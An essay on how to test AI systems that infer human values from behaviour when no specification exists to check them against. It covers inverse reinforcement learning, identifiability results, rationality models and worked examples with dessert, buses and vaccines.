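# Testing a system that infers human values when there is no independent specification of those values

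## What does a value-learning system infer, and why is there no answer key?

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from data about them, mostly records of what they do and say, instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. Researchers took up this approach because fixed goals are hard to write. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, gives the example of a very capable machine told to cure cancer. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on, and a designer who tried to list every such exclusion would probably miss some. A machine that had learned what people value could work out the exclusions itself.

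Most software has a specification, a statement of what the program should produce, and testers check the output against it. Designers use value learning because they have no such statement for human desires, so they also have nothing to check the learned values against. Which tests are still possible, and how much they can show, depends on what the system infers.

### An early complete design

Tim Freeman worked out one such system in detail, including source code, in "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence". In *UCaRtMaAI paper*, a message to the SL4 mailing list named after that title's acronym, Freeman (2007) defended the design against objections from Wei Dai, another contributor.

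Freeman's machine watches people and generates many candidate explanations of what it has observed. Each explanation covers together what the people believe, what they want, and how their minds work, which he calls "Mind-Physics". The machine explains everybody it observes at once, so one person's behaviour affects how it interprets another's.

Many candidates will fit the same observations, and the machine needs a way to rank them. Freeman uses the speed prior, a rule due to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A prior is the weight that a hypothesis carries before the data come in. To apply the speed prior, one writes each hypothesis as a computer program and charges the program for its length and for the time it takes to run. In a common simplified form, the weight of a program p is

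w(p) ∝ 2^−(length of p in bits + log₂ of its running time)

so one additional bit of length halves the weight, and so does a doubling of the running time. Suppose two explanations fit the records of a household equally well, and one takes 1,000 bits to write down and the other 1,010. If they run equally fast, the shorter one weighs 2^10, or 1,024, times as much. This is why Freeman expects the simplest explanations to dominate the result. The rule amounts to a bet that simple accounts of human minds are more often true, and the machine's conclusions about people depend on that bet.

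Each explanation expresses goals as a utility function (often called a "reward function"), a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it. Freeman requires a non-negative whole number with a ceiling, for example from 0 to 1023, the range that ten binary digits can hold. The ceiling is meant to answer one of Dai's objections. Adding a constant to every value of a utility function, or multiplying every value by a positive constant, doesn't change the choices of the person it describes. Behaviour therefore cannot reveal the scale, and without a common scale there is no evident way to add one person's wants to another's. Freeman replies that many of these variants overflow a bounded scale, and that an explanation that overflows contributes nothing to the result. This rules out many variants but not all. For example, a function whose values run from 0 to 100 still fits if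 every value is multiplied by ten or increased by any whole number up to 923.

Freeman compares utility between people by estimating everyone's on the same scale, from 0 to 1023, and having the machine take a weighted average. He argues that people compare wants all the time, so some algorithm can too. Almost anybody, he says, would agree that one person's desire to stay alive tomorrow outweighs another's desire to eat dinner tomorrow. This example shows that comparison is possible in an extreme case, but not that giving everyone the same maximum produces the right answer in ordinary cases. If the shared maximum produced wrong answers, no amount of watching people choose would reveal the mistake.

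Some numbers in the design do not come from inferred wants. In Freeman's (2007) *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, the machine multiplies each benefit to a person by a "compassion" coefficient and each harm by a "respect" coefficient. He guessed that respect should be about ten times compassion and proposed refining that ratio with videos of violent crime. At that ratio, the machine would take something worth 5 points from one person only if others gained more than 50. If the coefficients were equal, it would move money, or even internal organs, to whoever needed them slightly more. If respect were set far higher, it would tend to do nothing, since almost any act harms somebody slightly, if only by using up oxygen. So the machine could estimate everyone's wants perfectly and still behave badly because of the ratio its designer chose.

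### The apple, and four places to go wrong

Dai's other objection was that interpreting a request involves circular reasoning. Suppose a person says to the machine, "please get an apple for me." The machine has to work out whether to buy one or pick one, and which shop to use if it buys one. The request is itself an action, which the speaker chose for its expected effects. Those effects depend on what she thinks the machine will do when it hears her, which in turn depends on the machine's beliefs about her expectations, and so on.

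Freeman answered that the circle stops early. Each explanation takes the speaker's estimated state of mind and outputs, among other things, what she expects the machine to do. Any further reflection has to happen inside the model of her beliefs, and it cannot go on forever because the prior favours simple models. Freeman wrote that he did not know what the speaker really wanted in Dai's example, because the answer depends on past behaviour that Dai had not described and on a computation too large for Freeman to do himself.

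All such systems have roughly the same parts, and the apple example shows how each could fail. The *world model* represents the surroundings and predicts what happens next. An error there sends the machine to a shop that has closed, or leads it to offer the speaker a wax apple. People tend to notice these mistakes because anyone can check whether a shop is open.

The speaker's *beliefs* are harder to infer. Suppose she wrongly thinks there are apples in the kitchen, so she has in mind a walk of ten steps. A system that assumes she knows there are none will infer that she wants an apple badly enough to justify a drive into town. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, treat the inference of beliefs as a separate problem. They argue that surface signals are not enough, and that an observer has to track who told a person what, in what order and how credibly. In the kitchen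 example, that might mean knowing that her son told her this morning he had bought apples, that he later messaged her to say he had eaten them, and whether she read the message.

The *rationality model* is the system's assumption about how a person's beliefs and desires turn into actions, including mistakes. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which plans only a few steps ahead and allows for the possibility that the person it observes does the same. In the article's example, someone goes to open a refrigerator without realising that they may need both hands free. A system with this sort of model can recognise a failed attempt to fetch an apple, whereas one that assumes flawless planning has to conclude that the person's goal was to stand at the closed refrigerator with full arms.

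Finally, the *utility function* may be wrong while everything else is right. Perhaps the speaker wants fruit for a pie and would be as happy with pears, or wants one apple today when the system has concluded that she wants a regular supply. The errand may not reveal the error, because the system still brings her an apple and she thanks it.

Errors in different parts of the inference can also offset each other. The same request could come from a speaker who cares a little about apples and believes the kitchen is full of them, or from one who cares a great deal and knows the kitchen has none. Later proofs show that observing more behaviour won't necessarily distinguish between such speakers.

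### Inverse reinforcement learning

The standard technical name for inferring a utility function from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a Bayesian version, which one can write as

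P(U | D, M) ∝ P(D | U, M) × P(U)

Here U is a candidate utility function, P(U) is its prior, D is the record of a person's choices, and M is what the system assumes about the person's beliefs and rationality. A candidate gains credibility the more likely it is that someone with those desires, choosing as M assumes, would have done what this person did. Under the simplest M, people choose almost optimally. Evans and colleagues object that people often do not, because they hold false beliefs and plan imperfectly. Freeman's design goes further than the formula by treating M as unknown too and inferring it together with U.

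An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on M. A woman has walked to the corner shop for apples three times. The system starts with even odds between two candidate utility functions, one that ranks convenience first and one that ranks freshly picked fruit first. Suppose that she knows about the orchard up the road, and that she would choose the shop nine times in ten if she put convenience first but only twice in ten if she put fresh fruit first. Three trips to the shop then have probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under the first candidate and 0.2³ = 0.008 under the second, so the system becomes about 99 per cent sure that she puts convenience first. Now suppose that she has never heard of the orchard. She would then go to the shop nine times in ten under either candidate, so the same three trips leave the odds even.

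How a tester can check the result depends on the system's purpose. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. *Ambitious* value learning looks for a utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a machine could pursue it more capably than people do. A tester can compare an imitator's actions with the person's, which serve as a rough answer key. But a system that is supposed to do better than the person has to depart from what the person did, and a tester cannot tell from the recordings whether a departure corrects a human mistake or introduces a new one.

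### Having, endorsing and acting

Someone who asks whether such a system has got human values right may be asking whether the inferred values are the ones people have, whether they are the ones people would endorse, or whether the system acts on them. These questions are easy to confuse.

A smoker might send the machine out for cigarettes every evening. An accurate account of the desires that drive his behaviour would give cigarettes a high number. But he may also wish that he did not want them, and he might reject that account as a guide for anyone trying to help him. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter makes this distinction about himself. He writes that his behaviour across many environments would reveal a desire for the esteem of others and for a comfortable life, but that he identifies with his reflective goals and would modify himself to pursue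 them better if he could. An inference could be right about the desires a person has and wrong about the ones he endorses, or the other way round.

*The Value Learning Problem* stresses that a machine able to work out what its makers intended has no automatic reason to do it. The paper compares such a machine to humans, who can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without concluding that contraceptives are abhorrent. Even a machine that does pursue the values it has inferred can fail to serve anyone. Freeman considers one that discounts future utility by 10 per cent a year in an economy growing by 20 per cent, where a unit of utility always costs the same number of dollars. A dollar's worth of benefit put off for a year grows to $1.20, which still counts for $1.08 after the discount. Waiting is therefore always the better choice, and the machine defers all gratification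 until circumstances change.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart from the machine's behavior alone. If it comes back without the cigarettes, it may have misread what the smoker wants, acted on his considered wishes instead, or disregarded both.

### Testing without an oracle

Software engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recounts the traditional idea that a test compares a program's result with an expected result. Testers call the source of the expected result the *test oracle*. It can be a list of answers or a second program that generates them. (The term has no connection with "oracle AI", a proposed kind of machine that only answers questions.)

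Software testing researchers call a program non-testable when it has no usable oracle. COINSE, a software-engineering research group, lists several causes in its course slides. Somebody may have written the program to find an answer that nobody has yet, in which case an oracle would make the program unnecessary. The output may be too large for anyone to verify. Or people may serve as the oracle and judge badly. All of these apply to value learning. Designers build the system because they lack the answer, a utility function assigns a number to more outcomes than anyone could review, and the reviewers would be the same fallible people whose desires the system is meant to infer.

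Testing is still possible. In *On Testing Nontestable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software-testing site that quotes her, gives the example of cosines, which always lie between −1 and 1. A program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72 degrees must therefore have a fault. Passing the check is much weaker evidence, since a broken program could return 0.9 when the correct value is about 0.31. If the tester also checked that an angle and its negative have the same cosine, a program that returned 0.9 for both would still pass. Each new check catches some faulty programs, but passing all of them does not show that a program is correct.

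Freeman's code contains a check of this kind. A routine tests whether utilities are reasonable given the limit on their size, and an estimate of 4,000 on a scale that stops at 1023 is a fault no matter what the person wants. His remark about life and dinner could serve as a second check, since a system that ranked one person's dinner above another's survival has presumably gone wrong. The size limit follows from the design, much as the bound on the cosine follows from mathematics, but the second check relies on a judgement that nearly everyone shares. People agree less in less extreme cases, so a mismatch with their judgement there is weaker evidence of a fault.

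Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, ran into this problem when he reviewed Freeman's paper on the blog Bayesian Investor. He thought the paper's concern over whether the machine would pay the grocer was misplaced. If property rights serve people well, he argued, a machine that models human utility correctly should reach that conclusion unaided. If it arrives at a different arrangement, he asked, why not accept that the arrangement is better, provided that other methods of verifying it show no flaws? He acknowledged that decent methods of verification might not exist. He also found no clear explanation of how the machine would infer utilities from behaviour, though he had not read the source code. His argument depends on the proviso about verification, because without other methods a tester has no specification to check against and cannot tell whether an unpaid grocer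 is a bug or an improvement.

### Why not ask people?

People's replies when asked what they value can't simply be treated as the missing specification, because the replies also need interpretation. Answering a questionnaire is an action, like the request for the apple in Dai's example, and people choose their words with regard to who is listening and what will follow. To interpret a reply, the system needs the same models of belief and rationality that the reply was supposed to help check.

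People also know less about their own desires than the plan requires. *The Value Learning Problem* lists among its open questions how a system could learn to act as intended when its operators have "poor introspective access to their own goals and evaluation criteria". Nor could any survey cover everything people value. According to de Font-Reaulx (2025), people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so a system has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. He is optimistic about this because he thinks human values have a rational structure that lets a system infer some of them from others. For example, someone who knows that a cook wants her pie to turn out well can guess that she wants a good baking apple. If he is right, a system could estimate values far beyond anything people have said or done, but a tester would have no replies from people to compare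 with those estimates.

The comments under *What is ambitious value learning?* contain a more careful version of the proposal. A system would first learn only how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, perhaps with safety, company and time to think. It would learn the full utility function later, from the lives that followed. The post's author replied that this still assumes people are not mistaken when they describe how they want their lives to go, even if they may be mistaken in everything else they do. The commenter conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. The author granted that a false assumption might still produce a utility function close enough for a very good future. That is a fair point, but a tester would still have no way to find out how close the function was.

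A person's replies may also depend on their history. The same discussion describes a person who would adopt one set of considered goals after hearing moral argument A and a different set after hearing argument B. Two honest interviews could then produce two different answer keys. The participants disagreed about whether a single correct key exists even in principle. The author suggested that one could imagine ranking every possible course of action, taking the best, and finding a utility function that recommends it. A critic answered that "best" already presupposes the standard at issue, and that anyone doing the ranking would keep worrying about mistakes by a standard they could not properly describe. The dispute makes little practical difference to a tester, who cannot use a key that nobody can produce, even if it exists.

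Testers still have several partial checks. They can hold back some recordings of people during learning and see whether the system predicts what those people did next. They can run the inferred world model forward from a chosen starting point and ask whether the simulated future is believable, or whether people would accept it. They can have the system render an inferred state as a picture, map or text, and inspect it for errors. They can show the system recorded events and compare its moral judgements with people's. They can also try the whole method first on artificial agents whose utility functions the experimenters wrote, so that the correct answer is known.

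## What does correct prediction of people's behaviour show?

Predicting what people do next is the easiest of these checks to run, because it needs only recordings that the designers already have. The testers divide the recordings in two. The system only watches, both when it learns from one part and when it is tested on the other, the held-out data, which it hasn't seen before. In the test, it is shown the opening of each held-out recording, such as a woman finishing her main course in a restaurant, and gives a probability for each thing she might do next. The testers then compare those probabilities with what she did.

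Testers usually want to measure both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the person did what the system rated most likely. Calibration is how closely the system's probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, things rated at 80 per cent should happen about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the woman orders dessert on 80 evenings in 100. A system that gives dessert a 99 per cent chance every evening is as accurate as one that gives it 80 per cent, but it is badly overconfident. The log score, which averages the logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened, reflects this difference. It is −0.93 for the overconfident system and −0.50 for the calibrated one, and values nearer zero are better. A simple tally of her past dinners would also score −0.50, so testers should check that a value-learning system scores better than such a tally.

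Poor predictions show that the system has got something wrong, for example when events it rates as 95 per cent likely happen only 60 per cent of the time in a large sample. As with the apple, they don't show which part is at fault. The woman may have skipped dessert because the kitchen had run out, because she thought it had, or because she doesn't much like dessert. The error may also come earlier, when the system works out what people are doing. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine a system that learns from film of two co-pilots. Someone attacks one of the pilots, and he hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether that blow is evidence about his values, and whoever chooses the software that labels actions in the film is already assuming an answer.

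Only watching people is safe because a wrong prediction does not affect them, but testers can then check only predictions about situations that come up anyway. De Font-Reaulx points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. Nobody has recordings of how people respond to technologies that do not exist yet or catastrophes that have not happened. Records of ordinary life also have gaps. Steinhardt and Evans note that an online service may log a student reading course notes every day but have no record of the exam she was reading them for. De Font-Reaulx adds that such gaps matter more as a system becomes more capable. Software that only picks the next song needs to be right about music, but a system that can influence far more outcomes must correctly infer how people value all of them.

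### A thousand dinners

A good score is harder to interpret than a bad one. Suppose the woman takes dessert with probability

P(dessert) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·d))

where d is how much more utility she gets from having dessert than from skipping it, and b is her rationality, meaning how reliably her choices follow her utilities. If b is zero she might as well toss a coin. If b is large she nearly always picks what she prefers, and if b is negative she tends to pick what she likes less. Researchers call someone who chooses by this kind of rule, with a positive b, Boltzmann-rational. Here are three combinations of b and d.

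| Rationality b | Utility difference d | Predicted chance of dessert | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.8 | dessert |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.8 | dessert, half as strongly |
| −1 | −1.386 | 0.8 | to skip dessert |

In every row b times d is 1.386. Since exp(−1.386) is 0.25, the formula gives 1/1.25, or 0.8.

If the system observes a thousand dinners and she orders dessert at 800 of them, each row of the table gives that record the same probability, 0.8^800 × 0.2^200, so the system has no reason to change its odds. If it started with odds of ten to one that she wants dessert rather than wants to avoid it, the odds would still be ten to one after a thousand dinners, or after a million.

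The dinners rule out many combinations of b and d. A system that assumed b = 1 and d = 0.5 would predict dessert only 62 per cent of the time, and over the same thousand dinners its odds against any row of the table would fall by a factor of about 10^32. The recordings therefore determine the product b·d very precisely but give no information about b or d separately.

Which row her assistant used would matter a good deal to the woman. If it inferred that she wanted dessert, it would offer her the menu, and if it inferred that she wanted to skip dessert, it would ask the waiter to keep the menu away. Halving d has milder consequences, because she wants dessert either way, but it would halve the weight of her wishes in a scheme like Freeman's that adds up different people's utilities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities,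 describes the same trade-off, in which rescaling the reward can leave the observable choices unchanged if the assumed noise changes to match. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention before they can say what travellers would pay to save an hour.

### What behaviour leaves open

Mathematicians have worked out how far this ambiguity goes. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations (states), the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. If the person always takes an action called a₁, and R lists the reward in every state, the condition is

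(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)^−1 R ≥ 0 for every other action a

P_a contains the transition probabilities under action a, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. (I − γP_a₁)^−1 R is the total future reward from each state if the person keeps acting as observed. So the inequality requires that a single departure from this behaviour would never increase her expected future reward.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever she does, because any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one for which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That rule produces a usable answer, but the recordings give no reason to prefer it to other rules. A test that scores probabilities can easily rule out the all-zero reward, because under the dessert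 formula an indifferent person orders half the time, and this woman doesn't.

Other ambiguities remain even when the system predicts probabilities perfectly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational person whose b is known, two kinds of change to the reward function do not affect behaviour.

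One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′. If the discount factor γ is 1, and Φ is 10 for the café and zero elsewhere, the woman gains 10 points whenever she walks in and loses 10 whenever she walks out. Over a whole life these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on where she started, so they give her no reason to choose differently. But a tester who read the altered reward function would think she loves entering the café and hates leaving it.

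The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Say a man takes a bus that is equally likely to be early or late. Either outcome might be worth 5 to him, or being early might be worth 1,010 and being late −1,000. The average is 5 in both cases, so he boards the bus either way. Then the company changes the timetable, and the bus is late nine times in ten. The trip is still worth 5 on average with the first set of rewards, but −799 with the second.

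Skalse and colleagues don't regard all of this as a defect. If the purpose is to find the best behaviour in the same environment, most of these reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so any of those will do. The bus example shows what goes wrong when the environment changes. They prove that if an action's transition probabilities differ between the environment where the system learned and the one where it acts, a reward function that fits the learning data perfectly can assign that action any value. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, so it doesn't apply to simpler reward functions. But people do care how things turn out, so that assumption doesn't seem unreasonable to me.

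A better algorithm wouldn't help with any of this, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, they also lead to the same distribution of recordings, so no method that works only from the recordings can tell them apart.

### When rationality is unknown too

The results of Skalse and colleagues assume that b is known. In the restaurant example, a tester who knew that b was 1 could calculate that d was 1.386. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It replaces b with a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and supposes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Testing predictions on held-out behaviour would give this observer no new information, because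 every prediction would already be correct.

The basic result is that any reward function fits a person's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that follows the rule "whatever the rewards are, behave as this person behaves". Nobody would find that planner believable. The usual remedy for far-fetched hypotheses is to prefer simple ones, and the main theorem concerns whether that helps here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour is enough to work out that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the program for the behaviour alone. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because each adds only a few lines of code to the program for the behaviour. The first combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. The second combines a greedy planner,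 which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third puts a minus sign on both the planner and the reward from the second, so the person gets −1 for everything she does and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A believable account of a person has to contain more than the absurd pairs do. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to record how strong such effects are, for which goods and in which people. This makes it longer, so a preference for short programs favours the absurd pairs. That preference also can't separate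 a believable pair from its exact reverse, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs.

This argument proves its claims about the absurd and reversed pairs, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The proviso is needed because one could invent a language in which the true account of a person is a single symbol. The claim that a believable pair must be longer is a conjecture. The evidence for it is the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality, and I find it plausible.

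Freeman's design, which weighs explanations by length and running time, seems to have the same problem. An appendix to the paper covers measures that count computing time, and the greedy planner is fast because it only looks up which action earns the point. Explaining everybody at once wouldn't obviously solve the problem, because the machine could reverse the values it assigns to everybody. On Freeman's scale, it would replace each utility u with 1023 − u, which stays within bounds, and assume that people pursue the lowest number.

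Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without the theorems. In his "easy goal inference problem", a system has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He considers even this version wide open. A simple model of human error has been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be enough for designing a city. Predicting a person's behaviour more accurately only makes a machine better at imitating that person. For a machine meant to outperform the person, he calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair".

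### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a rationality model and hope that it is close enough to real behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They concluded that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the standard models as known to be wrong in most applications.

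Suppose a man at the restaurant likes dessert so much that he would choose to skip it only one evening in 100,000, which makes b·d about 11.5. But the waiter forgets his order one evening in a thousand, so he goes without dessert about that often. A system that doesn't account for the waiter's mistakes makes excellent predictions of whether the man will have dessert, but it estimates b·d at 6.9, about 40 per cent too low.

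Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that infers that he enjoys boring tasks predicts his actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that correctly infers his goal could score 100 per cent, but a few small errors about how he pursues it would bring its score below 99. A tester who chose by accuracy would then pick the system that is wrong about the person's values.

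They consider the obvious objection that someone who really understood the goal would predict the details better, such as which chapter a student reads next. They reply with an example from language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated a sentence as little more than a string. A theory closer to the mechanism does not always predict better. They suggest that testers concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100. I think that's good advice, though a tester needs some idea of the person's goal before knowing which day matters.

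Prediction can sometimes expose a bad rationality model. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One system assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. When she does finish, it attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began. The other system allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give far too much weight to immediate discomfort, and never assigns a high probability to her not caring. For Alice's next deadline, the first system should predict no particular finishing time, while the second should predict a late finish. Held-out recordings of other deadlines could therefore favour the better model.

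### Watching people in more settings

Since the trouble with the restaurant is that every dinner poses the same choice, an obvious reply is to watch people make different ones. Let the price of dessert vary, and write the woman's chance of ordering as

P(dessert) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d − c·x)))

where x is the price in dollars and c is what a dollar is worth to her. If she orders half the time when dessert costs 6 dollars, then d equals 6c whatever her rationality, and the testers have learned that dessert is worth 6 dollars to her. The thousand dinners at a single price could not have told them that.

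But changing the signs of b, d and c together doesn't change the predictions at any price. With the signs changed, the woman wants neither dessert nor money and reliably chooses what she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same distinction in general terms. If a person behaves optimally, observing her in a wide enough range of circumstances can remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing too few of them, but this may not help if her rationality is unknown.

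Observing someone of known rationality in varied environments does help, and this is relevant to the bus example. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares work in economics and machine learning, reports a proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments, even if it is not fully identified, when the transition probabilities in the learning environments are linearly independent. This means roughly that no environment is a mixture of the others. A passive observer has to wait for that variety, though, and the restaurant may never change its prices.

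People who are still learning provide another kind of variety. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which each of two actions produces an apple or a banana. In the extreme case, each fruit is equally likely whichever action a person takes. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she prefers. A beginner who doesn't know it reveals her preference by repeating an action that has just given her the fruit she likes and switching after she gets the other one.

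They also built an environment in which an experienced agent's behaviour does not reveal which of four candidate reward functions it has. After 500 demonstrations by a simulated learner, at the less noisy of two settings, their method gave the correct function a probability close to 1. These were artificial agents with known rewards, and the method used a correct model of how they learned. In a grid world with 25 candidates, when the method wrongly treated a learner as experienced, the probability it gave the true reward function had barely risen from the initial 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. It did much better when it treated the agent as a learner but had the details of the learning wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) continues this work with weaker assumptions about the learner than earlier studies made.

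### How much does a tester have to assume?

Few people would believe that a woman hates dessert, hates money and always does the opposite of what she wants. Perhaps a system needs only a few such common-sense judgements. A reader argued this in the comments on a blog post in which Armstrong defended the impossibility result. That morning the reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this single observation was enough to reject the reversed reward function and the one that makes him indifferent. A collection of similar examples would rule out many harmful candidates.

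Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular candidate is easy. But he expected many others to survive, including many simpler than the true one, and doubted that a few obvious constraints would be enough to find a safe one. The reader asked why the proportion of harmful candidates wouldn't at least fall. I think the reader has a point about the most extreme candidates. The knife is weaker evidence of how much the man values his health against his work, or of which habits he would call mistakes.

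Common-sense assumptions can also be false. Another participant in the discussion considered the rule that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Suppose that, for reasons nobody yet understands, human activity is making a terrible future more likely than random activity would. A system applying this rule would infer that people want that future.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) assume a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability, and experts who can compare pairs of action sequences by one value at a time. A neural network learns from these comparisons to score each value. The system then infers from an agent's choices how much weight the agent gives to each value. They ran it in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing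 routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The drivers' weights are hard to infer because the values are correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the most economical, a driver's choices give little evidence about which of the two she cares about.

Their worked example compares two routes for a trip. The congested route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so she takes the highway, even though it is slower and speed matters more to her.

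Inferring her weights from her choice gives a much less precise answer. She would choose the highway whenever her weight on efficiency was less than about 2.67 times her weight on sustainability. A driver who cares about both equally would also choose it, as would one who doesn't care about efficiency at all. Observing a thousand commutes between the same two places would not distinguish these drivers, although trips with other trade-offs would narrow the range of possible weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept this ambiguity. They count an inferred value system as correct if it ranks the options as the agent does, and they warn that the weights depend on the units of measurement.

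They rule out the reversed driver by assuming that no agent in the model prefers to work against a value and that every agent chooses rationally according to its values, with other considerations only breaking ties. They also assume that everybody understands each value in roughly the same way. These simplifications seem fair for choosing a road, but much less so for somebody who keeps ordering a dessert she has sworn to give up.

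### Can regret settle it?

Suppose the woman says after most desserts that she wishes she hadn't eaten them. Her remark doesn't settle whether ordering dessert was a mistake, because a remark is also an action, like an answer to a questionnaire, and Christiano's table of behaviour would include it. She may want to skip dessert but give in and regret it, or she may enjoy dessert and say otherwise because her friends are dieting. Both accounts can predict the order and the remark equally well. To choose between them, the testers have to assume that her stated regrets are a better guide to what she wants than her orders are.

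People make assumptions like that about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they could not have learned from observation alone. The two want to find the smallest set of these assumptions that a machine would need. They are wary of relying on a person's own judgement of her mistakes, because trivial things can change it. In surveys, the order of the questions changes how people describe their values. In an experiment on a famous puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

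Regret is more useful as evidence when it leads to action. If the woman asks the waiter not to bring the dessert menu, her request is hard to explain with any of the simple accounts in the table. Someone who wants dessert has no reason to ask. Someone who always tends to choose what she likes less would tend not to ask either, because asking would get her what she wants. A better account is that she plans sensibly in advance and gives in when the menu arrives. The request is therefore good evidence against models with one fixed b, which would fail on held-out data. It doesn't establish that her wishes when she plans are the ones that count.

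### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx's idea that a system can infer some values from others is a different kind of reply. It extends theory of mind, the ability to explain what people do by what they believe and want, from actions to desires. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A simple system may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. What she values is not having the flu, and she values the vaccination because she believes that it helps. For an outcome o that affects a single further outcome x, he calculates

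V(o) = r(o) + [expected value of x if o happens] − [expected value of x if o does not happen]

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam and that good health is worth zero. She believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. Then vaccination is worth −5 − (−15), or 10 points, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself.

A system that infers that Miriam likes injections and one that infers that she dislikes flu both predict that she will go to the clinic every autumn. If an equally effective pill becomes available, the first system has no basis for predicting that she will take it. A system with the right structure can predict her choice before anyone has seen her make one. Passive testing provided no such prediction for scorpions or unprecedented disasters. De Font-Reaulx also cites a large body of neuroscience in which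 expected-value calculations explain much of human motivation.

His method still needs some values to start from, and errors in those values carry over to the ones it infers. If the system gets Miriam's attitude to flu backwards, the formula makes vaccination worth −10, but a rationality model on which she picks what she likes less still predicts that she will go to the clinic. De Font-Reaulx is confident, as am I, that the French president's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. But he infers this by assuming that a stranger values his health and generally tries to get what he values. A system would need the same assumption to make that inference.

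## What can be learned by running the inferred world model forward?

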